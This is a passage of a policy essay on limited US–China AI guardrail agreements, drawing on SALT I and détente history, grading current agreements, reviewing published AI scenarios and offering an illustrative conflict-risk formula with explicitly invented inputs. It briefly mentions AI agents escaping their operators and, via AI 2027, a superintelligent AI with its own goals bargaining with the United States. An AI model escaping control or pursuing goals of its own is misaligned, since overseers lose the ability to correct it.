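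The two governments accuse each other of hacking. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a war. In October 2025, China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. The following month, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Beijing has denied involvement in such attacks. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, but if even some are true, hackers already have the hidden access to networks that a future attack would need.

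### Companies and other countries

Agreements between the two governments don't bind companies or other countries, where much of what matters happens. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, was the American industry's best-known opponent of chip controls. After he resigned in November amid a scandal, Beijing braced for tighter restrictions, according to NDTV Profit. Trump helped get him reinstated on 23 November. Chinese officials evidently thought that one executive's position could affect how much computing power their country would get, and no agreement between governments covers this kind of influence.

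Other countries had no part in the agreements either. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also disrupts some chip designers in Israel, according to Holland & Knight. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit AI training, they would need these countries to cooperate, because a company could otherwise move its training to a data centre there.

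### How SALT I moved the arms race

A limit on one part of a competition may move the effort to another. The best-known example is the interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972. For five years, neither country could build new silos for long-range missiles. Each could add missile tubes on submarines, up to a ceiling, only if it retired older launchers. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried.

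By then engineers knew how to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970 and the Soviet Union in the mid-1970s. The figures below are rounded from Pentagon counts. The Soviet launcher figure for 1972 includes launchers under construction, and the weapons totals include those carried by bombers, which SALT I did not cover.

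| | 1972 | 1976 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,350 | 2,350 | 2,350 |
| American strategic warheads and bombs | 5,700 | 8,400 | 9,200 |
| Soviet strategic warheads and bombs | 2,500 | 3,300 | 6,000 |

The number of launchers hardly changed, while the two arsenals together grew from about 8,200 weapons to 15,200. The United States could add weapons without building new silos. By 1979 it had put three-warhead missiles in 550 of its silos, so those silos held 1,650 warheads.

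The new missiles also made a first strike more tempting. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, it needs two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, but a single missile with ten warheads can destroy five, along with all the warheads they carry. Schelling had wanted arms control to reduce the advantage of striking first. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the implications of multiple warheads before they arrived.

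SALT I did not cause the warhead build-up, since the American programme began before the agreement. It also limited Soviet silo construction, which had exceeded 200 silos a year in the late 1960s. But it encouraged some new weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird tied his support for the agreement to funding for weapons it allowed, and the Pentagon started work on a long-range naval cruise missile that summer.

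American chip controls have had a similar effect, although China never agreed to them. When Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, they rented them abroad. After Washington restricted rental too, shares in China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, rose by as much as 9% in a day because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. An agreed cap on the computing power used to train a model would probably push laboratories to improve models in other ways, such as using better training methods or giving the trained model more computing power to work on a problem. Negotiators would have to decide in advance which of these to count.

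### The breakdown of détente

SALT I was part of the détente of the 1970s, in which Nixon and Kissinger hoped to practice linkage by offering arms control and trade partly in return for Soviet restraint elsewhere, for example in Vietnam. Congress then added its own condition with a law of January 1975 that tied normal trade terms to the freedom of Soviet citizens, including many Jews, to emigrate. Moscow responded by rejecting the trade agreement it had reached with Nixon.

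Relations worsened as the Soviet Union and its Cuban allies intervened in wars in Angola and Ethiopia. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev still signed a second arms agreement, SALT II, in June 1979, but it faced opposition in the US Senate. In late December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. He soon also restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

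Carter's administration had generally argued that SALT II was worth having whatever the Soviet Union did elsewhere. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, this argument could not win the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve the treaty. An agreement can therefore become linked to other disputes even when neither government chooses it, especially if the agreement needs votes from politicians who are angry about something else. The two governments still largely observed the SALT II limits until 1986, and the hotline and the naval agreement also survived.

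AI guardrail agreements do not need the Senate's approval, so they avoid the problem Carter faced, but a new president can easily drop them. Beijing can also suspend them over unrelated disputes. China suspended climate talks with the United States after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks, which had been held only once, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

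The next disputes may come soon, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and a new Congress takes office that month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told The Straits Times that Democrats, who won the midterm elections, were signalling a push for stricter chip controls. If Beijing responds to new controls by cancelling AI meetings, a direct line run by career officials would be more likely to survive than talks between trade negotiators.

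### Objections to guardrails

Some critics argue that guardrails make risky behaviour feel safe. Chinese officials, for example, compare military hotlines to seat belts for speeders. American scholars have made the argument more generally. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that rivals may feel freer to fight smaller wars if nuclear war seems unlikely. Ten years later, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that the resulting deaths offset the lives the equipment saved.

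Later evidence on seat belts has mostly gone against Peltzman. In a 2003 study, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers took more risks. An agreement between two governments on how to report accidents is also unlikely to make AI companies speed up, since their pace depends on competitors and investors. The argument is more plausible for armed forces. An admiral who trusts a crisis line might send drones closer to a rival's coast. The line is still worth having unless the extra risk outweighs the protection, but a government that uses it should also watch whether its patrols are getting bolder.

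Others worry that a modest agreement reassures the public and uses up political effort that a stronger one would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI, refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. The Chinese government took a similar view of the partial test ban in 1963, calling it a fraud on the people of the world and demanding the complete abolition of nuclear weapons instead.

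Beijing had a point about the limits of the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after signing it. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force. But a full ban was not possible in 1963, because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The partial treaty also dealt with radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public most.

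No treaty to limit AI is close to completion, so guardrails are not displacing one. People who want more than guardrails are also still arguing for it. Amodei followed his September essay with another that proposes a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors. But guardrails could still give voters false reassurance. A president who opposes strong regulation can point to "minimum guardrails" when voters ask what he is doing about AI, even though nobody has said what those guardrails are.

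The most common suspicion in both capitals is that the other side is using the talks to gain an advantage. Chinese officials tend to see American proposals as a trap set by the country that is ahead in AI. They have some reason to, given remarks like those of the former attaché Jeannette Chu, whom Chow quotes on learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities. American sceptics such as Remler fear that China, as the follower, will use negotiations to win easier terms while it catches up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

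Neither suspicion fits the existing agreements well, because they do not slow anyone down, and China did not get a delay in the chip rule from the talks. The suspicion of spying is more reasonable, and it is a good reason to limit messages to the technical facts the other side needs.

Both suspicions would be justified if the governments discussed limits on capability. Freezing each country's computing power at its present level would preserve America's lead, while setting the same maximum capability for everyone's models would let China catch up. Each government would probably propose the version that suited it and call the other a trap.

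### Whether narrow agreements grow

Supporters of guardrails often defend them as a beginning. VOA quotes Melanie Sisson of Brookings as saying that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation, and the Cold War offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban in 1963, then signed treaties to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 and to stop their spread in 1968. They opened the SALT negotiations in November 1969, agreed in 1971 to warn each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, and signed SALT I in 1972.

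Each step probably made the next a little easier. Officials learned how the other side negotiated, and SALT I led to a standing commission where the United States and the Soviet Union could raise complaints privately. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which made it safer to rely on those satellites in later agreements.

But the order of events does not show that the hotline led to SALT. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped produce both the hotline and the test ban. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, and both countries could count silos by satellite. The progress was also fragile. The two governments were about to announce the start of SALT in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the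 talks began fifteen months late.

Narrow agreements between rivals can stay narrow for decades. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, through several military crises, but have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China added a defence telephone link and several sets of rules to their 1998 maritime agreement, but none of these led to a limit on weapons.

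The AI agreements have also become broader but not stronger, since the Shenzhen understanding supposedly covers more than the Lima pledge but does not appear in any published text. McGuire suspects that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

Time is another problem, since nine years passed between the hotline and SALT I. Officials could gain useful experience from an incident channel over a similar period, but a cap on AI training would also need a reliable way to count chips.

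## Building the state into an AI scenario

Guardrail agreements can stay narrow for decades, so a writer may have to keep the United States and China in this state for much of a scenario. The writer needs a test that distinguishes it from similar states, and some idea of how much difference it makes.

### A test for the state

A scenario is in the limited-guardrail state when all of these are true:

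- Both countries are still racing to lead in AI, and each restricts what the other can buy.
- The two governments share at least one working limit or channel.
- No agreement between them caps AI development.

The first condition fails once one country has won the race or dropped out. It clearly held in late 2026, because the United States had just tightened its chip rules and China controlled exports of some advanced robots.

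The second condition is that both governments have accepted the limit or channel. A unilateral promise by Washington to warn Beijing about escaped AI agents would not count, nor would an understanding between American and Chinese laboratories.

The third condition is harder to apply in borderline cases. A writer can ask whether the agreement would make the leading laboratories train smaller models or train them later. A ceiling on computing power would do so, and a scenario with one belongs under a treaty. If the two governments only banned the use of data on dangerous viruses to train AI, the ban would restrict developers but hardly slow them, so the scenario would stay in the state.

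If the presidents meet warmly four times a year but have no working agreement, the scenario is still an unmanaged race, because good relations are not part of the test.

### Three grades of guardrail

Governments announce far more than they carry out, so a writer should grade each guardrail before deciding whether it works.

- **Declared:** both governments have said that the agreement exists.
- **Operating:** officials on both sides do something under it that outsiders can confirm, such as meeting, exchanging test messages or issuing orders.
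- **Tested:** a crisis has put it under strain. The writer also records whether it held.

A scenario needs at least one operating guardrail to pass the test. The Moscow–Washington hotline worked when it was tested in 1967, but the US–China defence telephone link failed in 2023, when Beijing refused Austin's call. A guardrail's grade can also fall, as it did for the US–China maritime safety meetings, which were operating until China cancelled them in August 2022 and regained that grade in April 2024.

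Applied to the agreements in force or promised in early December 2026, the grades look like this:

| Agreement | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Operating, after one confirmed session | Continuing through a dispute |
| AI incident channel | Declared | A named office on each side, or a test message |
| Lima pledge on nuclear use | Declared | Published orders from both militaries |
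| Shenzhen understanding on military operations | Not yet declared, since only the American side has described it | A text from both governments |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | Declared as a plan | Signature, then use |
| Rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Operating, after failing a test in 2022 | Meetings that continue through the next crisis |

The grades measure what outsiders can confirm, which sometimes differs from what governments do. For example, both militaries may be keeping the Lima pledge. The United States has written policies that match it, but no comparable Chinese order is public.

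The older military arrangements are working better than the AI ones. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review the year's encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They had also met in Hawaii in May. The Shanghai meeting went ahead the week the new chip rule took effect, but no public report has confirmed that month's AI session. A chip dispute puts little strain on a military channel, but it may have disrupted the AI dialogue.

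The memorandum has moved more slowly. In September the two militaries agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). In mid-November the Russian newspaper Kommersant relayed a South China Morning Post report that Beijing was keen but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the document should cover.

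By this test, the two countries were in the limited-guardrail state at the end of 2026. If a writer counts only agreements about AI, the countries qualify because of a single meeting in New York. A dialogue's grade should lapse if the sessions stop, and a year without one is a reasonable cut-off because the maritime reviews are annual.

### Where published scenarios put it

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known scenario of a US–China AI race, but it does not include this state. In its more hopeful ending, the United States makes a deal late in the story with China's AI, which is by then superintelligent and has its own goals. The United States offers it resources in deep space in return for cooperation. That deal does not qualify because the other party is an AI and the race is effectively over.

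Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forward from the present, asking at each step "what would happen next". The story could have included incident channels, but it moves from today's systems to superintelligence in under three years, which leaves little time for a notification office to matter.

The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, involves an agreement that goes further than the state allows. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) calls such an arrangement a "verified slowdown". The deal fails the third condition because its purpose is to hold development back.

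The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) comes closest to describing limited guardrails. It sets out five futures and scores each on six uncertainties, including global cooperation. The cooperation scale runs from rivalry that leads to fragmentation and conflict up to a world where military and strategic competition continues but "nations agree on shared AI governance standards". The ends of the scale mark plausible extremes for 2030, so the office apparently did not expect anything stronger than guardrails by then.

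Only one of the five futures, Augmented Growth, gets the top score for cooperation. In it, earlier accidents and misuse have led governments to agree that humans must stay involved in most military uses of AI. Compliance is partial and hard to confirm, and suspicion is growing that some countries are cheating. The safety standards come from allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, so the scenario includes a limited agreement between the United States and China only if China has also accepted the rule on military use. The Government Office for Science treats this as a good outcome for 2030 that may not last.

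Its other scenarios include no agreements. In Slow Burn, which scores 3 for cooperation, humans still supervise most military AI, and strong cyber defences prevent serious escalation. The scenario attributes neither to a deal between rivals. In Take-Off, the United States leads, China is close behind, and both neglect safety in an arms race.

The cooperation scale combines shared standards with stable supply chains, which is a drawback here because the two can move in opposite directions. In November 2026, Bessent described an understanding with China on military AI in the same week that Washington moved to cut off a supply of computing power. A single score would have to average the two, so writers who use the scale should score standards and supply chains separately.

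Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. RAND's summary, reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025), highlights three. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

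These three futures differ in who builds AGI and who benefits, and none depends on a limited agreement. "The Corked Bottle" could not include one because AI development has stopped, but "Cold War 2" easily could, as the first Cold War did. A writer could therefore write two versions of "Cold War 2", with and without guardrails, and compare the risk of war.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), suggests how rivals might enter the state. It models the race as a series of games, then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. These risks could give rivals a reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading, even while they compete with each other. Such cooperation is therefore a candidate for a guardrail, and it resembles Bessent's proposal to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state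 groups.

In a narrower example, from a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, funding for huge data centres becomes harder to find, and countries move towards a voluntary biosecurity framework through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. China is not an OECD member, so the framework would be a US–China guardrail only if Beijing joined it separately.

Writers have few other examples to work from. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that AGI's effect on competition between the two countries has been studied less rigorously than the technology's development.

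### Which variables should change

Guardrails should mainly affect the chance that an accident or a misread event leads to fighting, though declared agreements should barely affect it.

These agreements should also change the speed of crisis response, though usually by less than writers assume. In the imagined Shanghai hospital case, a faster link would have saved almost no time, but a question from Beijing might have saved days. Using invented durations, a writer might therefore cut Beijing's wait for an explanation from ten days to nine if the channel carries only notices, and to about five if it also carries questions.

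Training compute (the computing used to build models), capability growth and chip supply should all stay nearly where they were. In the briefing where he announced "joint guardrails", Trump also promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and said he would not let American companies build them abroad, according to the American public radio network NPR. If he carried that out, it would change where the world's computing power is located more than anything he agreed with Xi.

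"Nearly" allows for small effects. For example, if the two countries exchanged methods for testing models, a company might find a fault and release a model a few weeks late, but training would continue as before.

Disputes over chips affect the guardrail talks more than the talks affect chip policy. Such disputes can stop the talks, so each new export control in a scenario should raise the chance that the AI dialogue lapses.

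Guardrails and powerful AI are also likely to appear together in scenarios. Mythos led the two governments to resume talks in 2026, and accidents do the same in Augmented Growth. In a large set of imagined futures, those with agreements may therefore contain more capable and more dangerous AI than those without, even though the agreements did not cause the difference. To estimate the agreements' effect, a writer has to compare futures that are otherwise the same.

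### Estimating the effect on the risk of war

A short formula can show how much guardrails might reduce the risk of armed conflict between the two countries. It uses six quantities:

- *r* is the number of serious incidents a year.
- *p* is the chance that any one of them escalates to conflict.
- *T* is the number of years.
- *m* is the share of the escalation risk that comes from misunderstanding.
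- *e* is the share of *m* that guardrails remove.
- *h* is the added risk-taking, as a fraction. If *h* is 0.1, there are 10% more incidents because both sides feel safer.

Without guardrails, incidents lead to conflict at an average rate of *rp* a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of getting through *T* years without a conflict is exp(−*rpT*), where exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. Guardrails multiply the rate by (1 − *me*), because they remove part of the misunderstanding, and by (1 + *h*), because they may encourage boldness. So:

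chance of conflict = 1 − exp(−*r*(1 + *h*) × *p* × (1 − *m* × *e*) × *T*)

The inputs below are all invented. Suppose two serious incidents happen each year for ten years, and each has a 0.5% chance of escalating.

| Case | *m* | *e* | *h* | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Guardrails remove half the misunderstanding | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.7% |
| The same, with 25% more incidents | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
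| The same, with 50% more incidents | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.3% |
| Guardrails exist mostly on paper | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 9.3% |
| Most of the risk is deliberate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Most of the risk is misunderstanding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.8% |

In the third case the benefit disappears, because bolder behaviour cancels it exactly. This break-even point comes where (1 + *h*)(1 − *me*) = 1, or:

*h* = *me* ÷ (1 − *me*)

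With *m* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.5, that gives 0.25. If most of the risk is deliberate, as in the sixth case, about 5% more incidents would cancel the gain. The condition does not depend on the number of incidents, the chance of escalation or the number of years, so a writer can work out whether guardrails help without knowing how often incidents happen.

The size of the benefit depends on those quantities. If *p* is 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the same guardrails lower the ten-year risk from 1.0% to 0.8%. If *p* is 5%, they lower the risk from 63% to 55%. More incidents can easily outweigh this benefit. If AI agents raise the number of serious incidents from two a year to eight, the ten-year risk with guardrails would be 27%, almost three times the risk with two incidents a year and no guardrails.

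The historical record limits *p* only loosely. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, and none led to fighting. If each had carried a 0.5% chance of war, there would still have been a 41% chance of 180 interceptions without war, so the record does not rule out the invented figure. It does suggest that *p* for an interception is below about 1.7%, because at that level a peaceful run this long would happen only about one time in twenty.

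The value of *m* probably varies by type of incident. If the Pentagon is right that Beijing directs the interceptions, misunderstanding explains little of the risk at sea and in the air. It may explain much more of the risk from AI agents, because their operators can lose track of them. Suppose there is one military incident a year, with *m* at 0.1, and one AI incident, with *m* at 0.7. The average is still 0.4, but seven-eighths of the benefit now comes from the AI incidents. On these numbers, officials would do better to get the incident channel working than to refine the rules for ships.

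The formula overstates the benefit of guardrails by treating *e* as the same in every incident. China has tended to stop responding through the channels when relations were worst. If half the risk from misunderstanding occurs in such crises, when the channels have no effect, *e* averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. The ten-year risk is then 8.6%, and an 11% increase in incidents would cancel the gain from guardrails.

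It also treats incidents as independent. In practice, one incident may make the next more likely, or it may frighten both governments into caution, as the Cuban missile crisis did. A writer who expects incidents to cluster can model a crisis as a single event with a higher *p*.

### Common mistakes

Writers who follow the news closely tend to code a summit statement as a working limit. Counting announcements about the AI talks would show cooperation rising steadily, but only two sessions have been confirmed in three years. Trump's "joint guardrails" should leave *e* at zero until officials act on them. InfoCom pointed out that even the incident channel, which both governments have put in writing, had no start date when the White House announced it.

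Another mistake is to assume that détente slows AI. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He claimed China's position was the same. CBS News reported that after the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead.

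Warmer relations could even speed up Chinese AI if they led Washington to license better chips. The effect might be modest at first. In November the H200 was the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and Bessent said they were ordering few because China was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times. A writer who wants AI to slow down in the scenario needs another cause, such as a chip shortage, a technical obstacle or a treaty.

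Writers also tend to leave the state in place once they have introduced it. Its present calm depends partly on political timing. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, and that reason for calm will no longer apply after the congress. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient over the chip rules but might still act.

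A simple correction is to give the state a chance of ending each year. If that chance is 20%, another invented figure, and the guardrails never return once they lapse, they would last about four and a half of the ten years on average. In the example with *m* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk of conflict would be about 8.7% instead of 7.7%, so more than half of the benefit would be lost.

The writer should also decide what ends the state, because what happens next depends on it. A new president who ignores the dialogue returns the two countries to an unmanaged race, while an AI disaster that frightens both might push them into a treaty. If one side gains a decisive lead, it may no longer care about the future losses that discouraged it from cheating, and the guardrails could fail without any announcement.
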